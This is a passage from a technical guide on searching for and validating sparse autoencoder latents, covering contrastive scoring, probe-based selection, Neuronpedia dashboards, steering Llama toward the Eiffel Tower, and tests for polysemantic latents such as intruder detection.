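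If a rule accepts a text when any latent in a set fires, adding a latent can never remove a false positive. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) chose sets of latents for nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and tested them on new text. Recall was mostly 0.95 or higher, but precision was limited, partly because some latents respond to the first token. Neuronpedia's filter removes latents of this kind.

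Baker's ESSI decides how many latents to keep by training probes. It works on the image generator SDXL-Turbo, in three steps:

1. It generates 25 images of each of 20 objects, such as birds, sandwiches and waterfalls. A segmentation model marks the patches of each image that show the object.
2. It ranks latents by how much larger a share of the total activation they take up on the object's patches than on the patches of the other objects.
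3. It trains a probe on all latents to tell patches that show the object from the rest of the same images. It then looks for the smallest number $k$ of top-ranked latents, up to 64, for which a probe keeps 95% of that accuracy:

$$k = \min\{\,j \le 64 : \text{acc}(\text{top } j) \ge 0.95 \cdot \text{acc}(\text{all})\,\}.$$

A binary search finds $k$ after training only a few probes.

Baker tested the chosen latents by using them to remove objects from images and to add new ones. The removal score averages the share of images from which the object disappears and the share of other images whose own object survives, so doing nothing scores about 0.5. ESSI scored 0.91, and SAeUron, an earlier method that generates images to try out its settings, scored 0.96. Baker scored additions by dividing the change in a classifier's score for the new object by the change in its scores for the others. ESSI's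 best result was 2.64 and SAeUron's was 2.59, a difference too small to rank them from a single random seed.

ESSI's main attraction is that it needs little compute. It takes about 28 trillion operations to choose latents for one object, roughly 9,000 times fewer than SAeUron. However, the scores of 0.91 and 2.64 both used an edit strength that Baker found by generating images, which takes another 31 quadrillion operations. With those included, ESSI needs about one-eighth as many operations as SAeUron. With the automatic strength, which takes little compute to set, ESSI scored 0.83 for removing objects and 1.99 for adding them.

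Two older methods of choosing latents for a probe take as much computation as ESSI and, with the automatic strength, also scored 0.83 for removal. ESSI doesn't choose the layer. It also did badly on some objects, with a removal score of 0.51 for "human" compared with 1.00 for frogs. Baker notes that the image model isn't guaranteed to represent every concept with a few latents. The 95% accuracy target can also be too easy for small objects. If an object covers only 5% of the patches, a probe that always predicts "not the object" already meets it, so a target based on F1 would be safer. It should be possible to apply the method to text by marking tokens instead of patches, but Baker tested it only on images.

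Scores can also miss latents that belong to the set. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) took the 100 latents with the best contrastive scores and replaced the lower half with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the random sets steered the model better than the original 100. They attribute this to feature splitting. When a feature splits into several narrower latents, one may score high and the others low. Their method therefore selects fewer latents by score, then adds the latents with the most similar directions to each one, at reduced strength.

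This improved steering in all 24 comparisons on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, by 1.4 percentage points on average and 4.5 at most. Searchers can find such neighbours themselves with a function in Neuronpedia's *Inference Server* that takes one latent and returns the others in its SAE with the most similar directions.

Latents with similar directions don't always have related meanings, though. Liu and colleagues list the five latents that scored highest for toxic language in Gemma 2 2B. Two have fitting labels, about anger and vulgar sexual expressions. The other three have labels about art and design, differing values in relationships, and medical test results. Those three labels could be wrong, or the latents could reflect some accidental difference between the texts. The neighbours with the most similar directions, with cosines of 0.44 to 0.54, all belong to the three latents whose labels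 don't fit. The neighbours of the other two have cosines below 0.3 but much more relevant labels, such as "profanity and strong negative emotions".

A searcher with labelled data who only wants to detect a concept may not need to choose latents. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compared the best single latent with an ordinary probe in a model that predicts protein structures. For helices, the probe's F1 was 0.85 and the latent's was 0.73. For strands, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. A probe trained on all the latents recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's F1 in the main part of the model, so the SAE had kept the information but spread it over many latents.

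### When the two sets differ in other ways

A contrastive score picks up every difference between the two sets of texts. If the toxic texts come from a forum and the clean ones from an encyclopaedia, latents for usernames and slang will score well. Length also affects the score because a longer text gives each latent more tokens to fire on, so it is sensible to cut all the texts to the same length.

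*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that many supposed reasoning latents respond to a few words. The researchers compared worked solutions with general web text, in 64-token pieces, and kept the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's d for each combination of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each latent into web text that contained no reasoning. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. Counting only large effects, the share was 23% to 66% in the main experiments.

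The researchers tested 248 of the remaining latents with Gemini 3 Pro, which had up to ten rounds to write texts without reasoning that activated a latent, and to paraphrase reasoning so that the latent did not activate. None of the 248 passed. The test is so strict that a latent that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly would probably fail it. The result is good evidence against calling any of these latents "the reasoning latent", but the researchers acknowledge that the model under study could still represent reasoning across many latents at once.

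They also suggest why SAEs might favour such cues. The sparsity penalty shrinks every activation by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. As a simplified example, suppose the penalty subtracts 0.2 from each activation. A recurring word such as "wait" has strength 1 along one direction. The reasoning that accompanies it also has a total length of 1, but is spread evenly over 100 directions, so its strength along each is only 0.1. The SAE keeps 0.8 of the cue and loses the reasoning completely. The researchers offer this argument only as motivation for their tests.

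The best remedy is to break the link between the concept and its usual cues. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) does this for reasoning relations by adding texts that express the same relation without the usual cue words, and texts that use the cue words in ordinary content without the relation. It keeps the chosen latents and activation thresholds fixed throughout. To do the same for flattery, a searcher could write praise that avoids phrases like "great question", and a history text that calls the national debt "the great question of the day". A latent for flattery should fire on the praise but not on the history text.

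Matched pairs are another good control. Klotz and colleagues edited photographs to change a single attribute, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off. With one common SAE design, larger SAEs matched the annotations of the bird photographs better but responded less well to the edits, so some of those matches must have come from things that tend to occur with the annotated attribute. The equivalent for text is to rewrite each positive example with as few changes as possible so that it no longer contains the concept. ESSI's probes already have some of this control, because they compare patches of the same image, which share a prompt and style.

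### When to use labels and when to use examples

A label search is the best starting point for someone who has no example texts or wants a quick look across many layers and models. It takes seconds and doesn't require running anything.

A single text works better when there is a particular output to explain. In one case from the Qwen team, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by their activation on that answer and found one for Chinese text, without having to guess how an explainer would have described it. Suppressing that latent stopped the mixing.

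Assembling two sets of texts is worth the extra work when the concept is a tone or behaviour that labels tend to describe badly, or when the searcher needs to report how often a latent correctly indicates the concept. The sets can be fairly small. *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained a linear classifier on the latents' activity over a small collection of secure and vulnerable code to find latents that distinguish the two. Existing tags can also save much of the labelling, as Jørgensen and Hansen found with Stack Exchange posts.

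It usually makes sense to combine label search with scoring on labelled texts. A searcher can take the first 20 results of a label search and score each one on the labelled texts. Neuronpedia's server supports this by returning one latent's activations for a whole batch of texts. Scoring every other latent in the same SAE then shows what the label search missed. If ten latents have an F1 above 0.5 and the label search returned six of them, its recall is 60% by that standard.

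The labels of the other four are worth reading. Some may suggest better search terms. For example, "Q/A transition points in educational content" would do so for an organized tone. If several labels mention forum usernames or page headers, the two sets of texts probably differ in more than the concept, and the searcher should fix the texts before trusting the scores.

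## Reading a latent's dashboard

A latent's dashboard mostly shows how the latent behaved on a stored sample of text. A user needs the custom-text test or the steering tool to see what the latent does on other text.

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration by steering an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a latent for the Eiffel Tower. Public SAEs covered seven of the model's 32 layers, from layer 3 to layer 27. Louapre searched their labels on Neuronpedia, read the top examples and kept 19 latents that clearly referred to the Eiffel Tower, excluding those about Paris in general, famous landmarks or the tokens "E" and "iff". Nine of the 19 were in layers 3 and 7, eight in layers 11 to 23, and two in layer 27. Layer 15 had only one clear match, latent 21576. Louapre started with it because researchers commonly expect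 middle layers to hold more abstract concepts.

### Label, density and output tokens

Neuronpedia's page for latent 21576 gives the label "Eiffel Tower" and, below it, the labelling method, np_max-act, and the explainer, Gemini 2.0 Flash. These details matter because explainers can give completely different labels for the same latent. On Neuronpedia's page about another method, *np_max-act-logits*, Gemini 2.0 Flash labels latent 1 at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B "con", while GPT-4.1-nano labels it "science/tech". The example text is "study population was non-consecutively included", so one model apparently described the letters and the other the subject. The np_max-act-logits method also gives the explainer the ten output tokens that the latent promotes most, so a label may partly describe output. Some labels have a score, and users can vote on labels or add their own.

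Latent 21576 has a density of 0.007%, which means it activates on about one token in 14,000. Density can show that a label is too narrow, though it can't confirm that a label is right. On Neuronpedia, a latent in the small model Pythia-70M whose label is about the word "search" has a density of 1.903%, or about one token in 53. "Search" appears less often than that in ordinary text, so the latent must respond to other things too.

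Even 0.007% seems a little high for the Eiffel Tower. At that rate, a book of 100,000 words would have about nine active tokens, and few books mention the tower that often. The sample may contain a lot of chat about travel, or the latent may also fire weakly on something else.

Extreme densities need a closer look. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a Llama latent with a label about climate change that was active on 96.67% of tokens. Neuronpedia shows a density of 0.000% for one labelled Gemma latent. The sample had 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens, so the rounded figure could mean anything from zero to about 600 active tokens.

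The lists of promoted and suppressed tokens come from multiplying the latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token. For latent 21576, the promoted tokens include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", and the suppressed ones include "resist" and "Neil". The scores range from −0.07 to 0.07, and none of the tokens is related to the tower.

The calculation skips the 16 layers after layer 15, where the model could still turn the latent's direction into words about Paris, so this result isn't evidence against the label. Unrelated tokens with equally small scores at both ends usually mean that the latent has little direct effect on the output. By contrast, a latent at layer 9 of another model, also on Neuronpedia, promotes "dashboard" in several spellings, with scores of up to 2.17, while its most suppressed token scores only −0.36.

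The token lists are most useful when they conflict with the label. A GPT-2 Small latent on Neuronpedia has one label about the Eiffel Tower and another about forms of the word "Eiffel". But it promotes "enberg", "itsch" and "orst", which look like the endings of German names, and its density is 17 times that of latent 21576. It probably responds to the beginnings of such names, not just to "Eiffel". A latent at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B has a label about user interfaces but promotes "example" and "typical", along with words for "example" in other languages (Neuronpedia). A search for "giving examples" would probably miss it.

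Another panel lists the latents with the most similar directions, which may include others that cover part of the same concept. Their labels may not help much in choosing between them. Ronge and colleagues took five latents with coffee-related labels from one layer and chose ten terms to suit each label. The intended latent was the most active for only two of the five groups of terms. Running all the candidates on the same texts is a better way to choose.

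Some dashboards also compare the latent with the model's neurons. For the Pythia "search" latent, the most closely aligned neuron accounts for only 1.0% of the direction's total weight, so the latent isn't just a copy of that neuron.

### Why the strongest examples flatter a latent

A latent's top examples are the texts on which it was most active, and they show only a small part of what it does, even when they look perfect. For latent 21576, the top examples' activations run from 4.77 down to 4.66, and each peaks on "el", the last piece of "Eiffel", mostly in travel advice. The user-interface latent was active on about 1,290 of the roughly 3.1 million tokens used for its dashboard, a density of 0.041%. Twenty top examples would cover less than 2% of those 1,290 tokens.

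Examples from lower in the range can look quite different. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model whose known bias did not show up in the strongest examples but did in the middle of the range. If latent 21576 also responds to the Louvre or to other towers, those responses would appear among the weaker activations. These examples still can't establish how the latent behaves on texts outside the sample.

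What a latent seems to represent also depends on the corpus its examples come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron that seemed to be about song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the ones that activated it most had nothing to do with song titles, and the apparent meanings of many other neurons shifted in the same way. The displayed examples for latent 21576 come from chat logs, in which people often ask for itineraries. In a corpus on the history of engineering, the same latent might seem to be about iron structures.

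*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that such examples only show a correlation. The tower, its name, Paris and tourism appear together in nearly all the Eiffel examples, so more examples of the same kind wouldn't show which of the four activates the latent.

Top examples also leave out the texts on which the latent fails to fire. A latent that fired on only one in ten mentions of the Eiffel Tower could still have perfect top examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* found a milder form of this problem in its labels, which had an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64. The paper attributes the low recall to labels that mainly described strong examples from one or a few languages and missed weaker ones.

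### A short test with custom text

The top examples can mislead, so Neuronpedia lets users run a latent on their own text. The most useful texts are those for which two or three plausible readings of the label predict different results, so it helps to write those readings down first. Another sentence about visiting the Eiffel Tower would be a poor test because every plausible reading predicts that the latent will fire. The table applies this method to latent 21576, using invented sentences, and its entries are predictions.

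| Test text | The tower itself | The name "Eiffel" | Sights of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| New positive: "Painters recoat the Eiffel Tower every seven years." | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Near miss: "Gustave Eiffel's company built a bridge in Porto." | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Near miss: "The Louvre is closed on Tuesdays." | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| Translation: a Russian sentence about the tower | Fires | Silent | Fires |
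| Paraphrase: "The iron tower built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris is still standing." | Fires | Silent | Fires |

The sentence about Gustave Eiffel is especially useful because the latent peaks on "el", before the model has read "Tower", so only the earlier words can indicate which Eiffel is meant. The paraphrase needs a few words after the description because the latent can't respond to the description until the model has read all of it.

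Users should also decide in advance what counts as firing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* counted a text without reasoning as a false positive only if it activated the latent at more than half of the latent's maximum on the original reasoning texts. It counted a paraphrase as a miss only if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Latent 21576 has a recorded maximum of 4.77, so its cut-offs would be about 2.4 and 0.24, and activations between them would be inconclusive.

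One sentence of each kind is enough to rule out a bad reading, but not to estimate a rate. If a latent fires on 20 out of 20 new positive texts, its true firing rate on such texts could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

### New texts that resemble the latent's own examples

Claire Tian, Katherine Tian and Nathan Hu automated the first row of this test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 short activating texts: the ten that activated it most strongly and five sampled with a preference for strong activation. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten similar texts, and the latent's sensitivity was the share of these new texts that activated it. The prompt did not include the latent's label, so an inaccurate label couldn't affect the result. In early trials, including the label had made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently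 because some labels were too general.

The test used an SAE with about a million latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but some with high label scores did not. Of the 1,347 latents with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth.

Flaws in the new texts did not cause most of these failures. Human annotators judged 62 texts that had failed to activate their latents, without knowing which texts these were. They rated 79% as indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. However, eight latents with high label scores had a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them the cause may be that the new texts began with the trigger.

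Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The decline appeared even in Matryoshka SAEs. A larger library may therefore have a latent that matches a query more specifically, but that latent is somewhat more likely to stay inactive on relevant texts.

These figures leave out most latents. Tian and colleagues included a latent only if at least 15 texts in a sample of 2 million tokens activated it and at least 90% of its shortened examples still activated it. In the million-latent SAEs, 79% of latents failed these requirements. The excluded latents activate rarely or depend on longer contexts, and they could well be less reliable.

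The test is also easy in one respect, because the prompt limited GPT-4.1-mini to varying the texts in ways that the examples already varied. Latent 21576 could get a perfect score on travel advice alone, even if it never fired on a text about the tower's construction.

### Near misses, translations and paraphrases

Near misses can quickly expose a wrong label. Ronge and colleagues tested a latent labeled "references to coffee" at layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B and found that it also fired on "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent for "Morocco" also fired on "morsel" and "morals". Another latent, whose label described exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fired on "exposure" in a passage about photography.

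Context can matter more than the labelled word. One latent with a label about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not fire on "coffee" alone but did fire after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Testing a word both alone and in a sentence is therefore useful. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to show what can go wrong, so the examples aren't evidence of how often it does. Their main coffee latent, at layer 18, behaved much as its label suggests and also worked in German and Japanese.

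*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) measured how often latents fail to fire across translations, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts between them, so the script can change without changing the wording or meaning. Karne selected latents in Gemma 3 27B that fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels described content. The table shows how often, in percent, these latents failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

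| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

One of these latents, labeled "Olympic athletes", fired on three versions of a sentence about a Polish skier but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Karne suspects the model saw less Serbian Cyrillic in training, which fits the results but hasn't been tested.

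The selection gives English and Russian an advantage, so the fairest comparison is between the two Serbian scripts. Karne also measured activations only at the last token of each sentence, and a latent that was inactive there may have fired earlier. The rates therefore probably overestimate how often a latent misses a concept in a whole text. They are still a good reason to test a latent in every language someone plans to use it in.

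### Steering towards the Eiffel Tower

After reading the dashboard, Louapre tried steering, first using Neuronpedia's tool to add the direction of latent 21576 to the model's activations. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. But when the prompt asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 produced a clear mention of the Eiffel Tower.

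Louapre then tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts. Another language model, GPT-OSS, rated each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$) and its fluency ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which counts as zero if any of the three ratings is zero. Strengths below 5 did almost nothing, and those well above 10 produced strings such as "E E E E E". The best was 8.5, about half the typical size of the activations at that layer and nearly twice the latent's recorded maximum. Anthropic had reported using five to ten times the maximum, which for this latent would be about 24 to 48. Llama produced gibberish almost every time the strength went above 20.

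On 400 further prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for instructions and 0.78 for fluency. Its harmonic mean averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the same model without steering but with an instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. The lowest harmonic mean above zero is 1, so an average of 0.44 implies that at least 56% of the steered answers got a zero on at least one rating. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also found that prompting beat steering with SAEs.

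Holding the latent at a fixed value, instead of adding to its existing value, made the model mention the tower more without lowering the other ratings. A lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repetition improved fluency. Steering eight of the 19 latents at once helped only slightly more, perhaps because they were redundant. Even with these changes, steering did not match the plain prompt.

The latent is therefore a poor substitute for telling a chatbot in one sentence to talk about the Eiffel Tower. The experiment does give the label some support, because adding the direction produced talk of the tower, which the list of promoted tokens gave no reason to expect. But a latent for the name "Eiffel" could have had the same effect, since "Tower" is the word that most often follows it. On this evidence, latent 21576 is a good candidate for mentions of the Eiffel Tower by name in English.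 Calling it the model's concept of the tower would require at least the tests with Gustave Eiffel, the Louvre, the Russian sentence and the paraphrase.

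## Latents that respond to several unrelated things

Some latents are hard to label because they don't have a single meaning. In one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, the same latent fires on both baked cookies and browser cookies. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) gives this and several similar examples. Researchers developed SAEs largely to remove such mixtures in neurons, but SAEs have removed only some of them.

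### Mixed, broad or badly labelled

A latent with varied top examples may be broad rather than mixed. For example, a latent for "yellow" may fire on birds with a yellow head, crown or throat. Klotz and colleagues use this example to explain how one latent can match several human annotations without being polysemantic. The examples may also share a rule that the explainer missed. Delphi labelled one latent "short substrings", but it fires on tokens ending in "u".

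*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) calls a unit polysemantic if it is associated with several unrelated concepts. It describes a broad unit $\theta$ as one that a larger SAE divides into narrower units with little overlap,

$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j} \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l.$$

A larger SAE could split the "cookies" latent in the same way, so the difference is whether the parts are related, which is a matter of judgement. One way to test a proposed rule is to try texts that it covers but the examples don't. For example, a latent for "yellow" should also fire on a yellow taxi.

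Whether a latent counts as mixed also depends on what the searcher wants. One of Levinson's GPT-2 Large latents fires on "too" in both "it was too hot" and "me too", so it mixes two meanings but is a good latent for the word "too". Its fuzzing score was 0.73, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A different training method replaced it with one latent for each meaning, and these scored 0.68 and 0.17. Levinson expects mixed latents to score badly on fuzzing, but this one scored higher than both replacements, probably because a single word is easy to describe.

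### How mixing misleads a search

Suppose the "cookies" latent is labeled "baked goods". A search for "website tracking" will miss it. A search for "baking" will find it, but anyone who uses it to detect baking will get false alarms from privacy notices. Its precision for detecting baking would be 0.90 on a collection of recipes where 90% of the mentions of "cookies" refer to food, but 0.05 on a collection of company web pages where 5% of the mentions do.

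A label can easily name only one of a latent's meanings. If the second meaning accounts for 5% of the latent's strong activations, a random sample of 20 of them will include no examples of it 36% of the time and exactly one 38% of the time. Delphi's prompt steers the explainer towards a single phrase, so one example may well not affect the label.

A label that covers both meanings instead lowers the latent's rank in searches for either one. For example, "cookies in cooking and in web technology" is less similar to a query about either meaning than a label for that meaning alone would be. If the explainer finds no connection between the examples, it may produce a vague label such as "nouns in various contexts", which won't rank highly for any useful query.

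### Why training leaves some latents mixed

An SAE probably has fewer latents than the model has concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, study what happens to the concepts left over. In one of their examples, an SAE has a single latent for two concepts with perpendicular directions. The first concept occurs alone in 30% of inputs, both occur in 10%, and the second never occurs alone. If the latent's direction is at an angle $t$ to the first concept's, the average squared error works out as

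$$0.3\sin^2 t + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2t).$$

A latent that represents only the first concept ($t = 0$) has an error of 0.100. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when the latent tilts about 17° towards the second concept, so training produces a slightly mixed latent. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. Hedging gets worse as an SAE gets narrower, unlike feature absorption, which gets worse with width.

One experiment measured hedging in trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents, continuing the training, and checking how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions. Hedging was much lower in SAEs with 65,536 latents than in those with 128, but it never reached zero.

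Mixing also depends on the SAE's sparsity setting, L0, which is the average number of active latents per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all 50 concepts. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed concepts, yet the SAE's reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE given the correct latents, so training favoured the wrong latents. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing but left many latents correct.

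For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, small sets of latents were best at detecting concepts when L0 was around 200. Many SAEs on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most SAEs in use are too sparse.

Concepts that often occur together are especially likely to share a latent. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) work out when sharing reduces error in a simplified model. A latent for two concepts produces less error than a latent for one of them if the two occur together more often than that one occurs without the other. Suppose salt and pepper appear together in 60 recipes, and salt appears without pepper in 40. A latent for salt alone leaves out pepper in 60 recipes, while a latent for both wrongly includes it in only 40.

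The model assumes that concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent, so it can explain why mixing may be the best solution but not how common mixing is in real SAEs. It also doesn't explain the "cookies" latent very well. Recipes and privacy notices seldom appear in the same passage, so the shared word is a more likely cause.

Finally, a latent's weak activations may follow no clear pattern, because its direction overlaps slightly with the directions of many other concepts. A higher threshold removes some of these activations, but it also removes correct weak ones.

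### Intruder detection

A latent can get a low label score because it responds to several unrelated things or because its label is bad. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) avoid this ambiguity by testing latents without labels. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if the person can't put the difference into words.

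In their test, a judge sees five numbered texts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other latents. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens in the four texts and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. The judge has to identify the intruder, and a random guess is right 20% of the time. The four activating texts come from the same decile of the latent's activation strength, and the latent's score is the judge's average accuracy over all ten deciles.

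Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents from four layers of the small model SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time, or 78% when the texts came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

Language models can do most of this judging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, although people tended to rate the latents as more interpretable than Claude did. Llama 3.1 8B is too weak for this task. It found only 27% of the intruders, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human scores.

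Accuracy was up to 20% higher on the strongest tenth of activations than on the weakest, but even on the weakest it was well above guessing. For the latents with the best overall scores, accuracy stayed above 75% at every activation level. Weak activations are therefore noisier on average, but for some latents they follow the same pattern as the strong ones.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five texts activate the latent, but one comes from a different tenth by activation strength. If latents only switched on or off for a single concept, the judge would have to guess. When four texts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the weak text 51% of the time, which rules out simple on-off behavior for most latents. It found a strong text among weak ones only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. Perhaps the strong text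 was the clearest example of the pattern, and one of the noisier weak texts looked more out of place.

A high score on the main test doesn't prove that a latent has only one meaning. Suppose that a latent has several equally common meanings, and that a perfect judge recognises them all. The judge looks for texts that share a meaning with no other text, and guesses if there is more than one. The expected accuracy is then:

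| Meanings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 75% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

A latent with two clear meanings would score above the human average of 64% on intruder detection. The "cookies" latent would probably score close to 100%, because the same word is marked in all four activating texts. Intruder detection is good at exposing latents with many meanings or no pattern, but it can easily miss a latent with two meanings.

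Intruder detection is most useful alongside a label score. If a latent scores well on intruder detection but its label scores poorly, the problem is probably the label or the scorer. If both scores are low, a new label is unlikely to help much. Intruder detection would be a good check on the diffuse latents whose labels scored poorly in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study.

For a whole library, Paulo and Belrose propose a cheaper test called example embedding scoring, which replaces the judge with a small embedding model. It compares a new activating text $q^+$ with $N$ known activating texts $e_i^+$ and $N$ non-activating ones $e_i^-$:

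$$\Delta^+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(q^+, e_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(q^+, e_i^-)\right).$$

A positive value means the new text is closer to the activating texts. The same calculation for a non-activating text, with the two groups swapped, gives $\Delta^-$, and the score is an AUROC based on both values.

An off-the-shelf embedding model's scores had a correlation of only 0.42 with the human intruder scores, perhaps because the model couldn't interpret the brackets. Fine-tuning it on about 300 units from another model raised the correlation to 0.78, about the same as the 0.75 for a language model in the same comparison. But all the units used for fine-tuning had good fuzzing and detection scores, so the method may be less reliable on latents that are hard to describe.

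### Are latents less mixed than neurons?

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with SAE latents on five sets of labelled texts, using Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1. For each concept in a set, they listed the 80 neurons or latents with the highest average activation, then measured how much the lists overlapped. For four parts of speech in Gemma, the overlap was about 38% for neurons and 18% for an SAE with about 16,000 latents. An SAE with about 65,000 latents had less overlap on all five sets.

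A unit can respond to two concepts and still tell them apart, for example if its activation is around 2 for one and around 8 for the other. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also measured how far apart a unit's activations are for the different concepts. If $f_i$ is the distribution of activations for concept $i$, $M$ is the average of the $k$ distributions and $H$ is entropy, the score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

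It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The table gives the average over all units in Gemma.

| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia classes | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| 16,000 latents | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 65,000 latents | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

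The latents do better on every set, but the measure probably exaggerates their lead. A unit scores 1 if all its activations come from one concept, and a latent that fires only a few times can do this by chance. The concepts are also coarse, so a latent that mixed football scores with tennis injuries would count as pure because both are sports news. The overlap figures can instead overstate mixing, because a clean latent for legal language would fire on both nouns and verbs and count as shared. The comparison is good evidence that SAEs reduce mixing, but 18% isn't an estimate of how many latents are mixed.

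### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Before researchers applied SAEs to language models, they had already seen that a false interpretation of a neuron can look convincing. The 2021 paper *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* describes neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. On questions from the website Quora, the neuron seemed to respond to song titles. On Wikipedia, its top examples were mostly sentences that began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

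To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top examples for a neuron, the top examples for a random direction in BERT's activation space, or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection of text each set came from, but not whether it contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across four collections of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

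The result for random directions is more worrying. If a random direction's top examples look as meaningful as a neuron's, a clear pattern in a unit's top examples is weak evidence that the model uses that unit to represent the concept.

The researchers' main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection of text occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to one another, and so similar. Annotators also differed widely in how readily they saw patterns, finding from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

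Some neurons had more stable associations. Within a single collection, the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections.

The study used dense neurons and one vector per sentence, so its figures don't apply to SAE latents, which are inactive on most text. Its advice to check top examples on a second, quite different corpus is still useful. An encyclopaedia or a collection of novels would be a good second corpus for a latent whose examples come from chat logs. A new pattern that activates the latent as strongly as the first suggests a mixed latent, while a much weaker one may be noise.

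### What to do with a mixed latent

One option is to sort the latent's examples into groups and label each group separately. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, divides their embeddings into five clusters, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro label each cluster from its 20 strongest texts. It then generates texts from each label and measures by AUROC how well the unit's activation separates these texts from ordinary ones.

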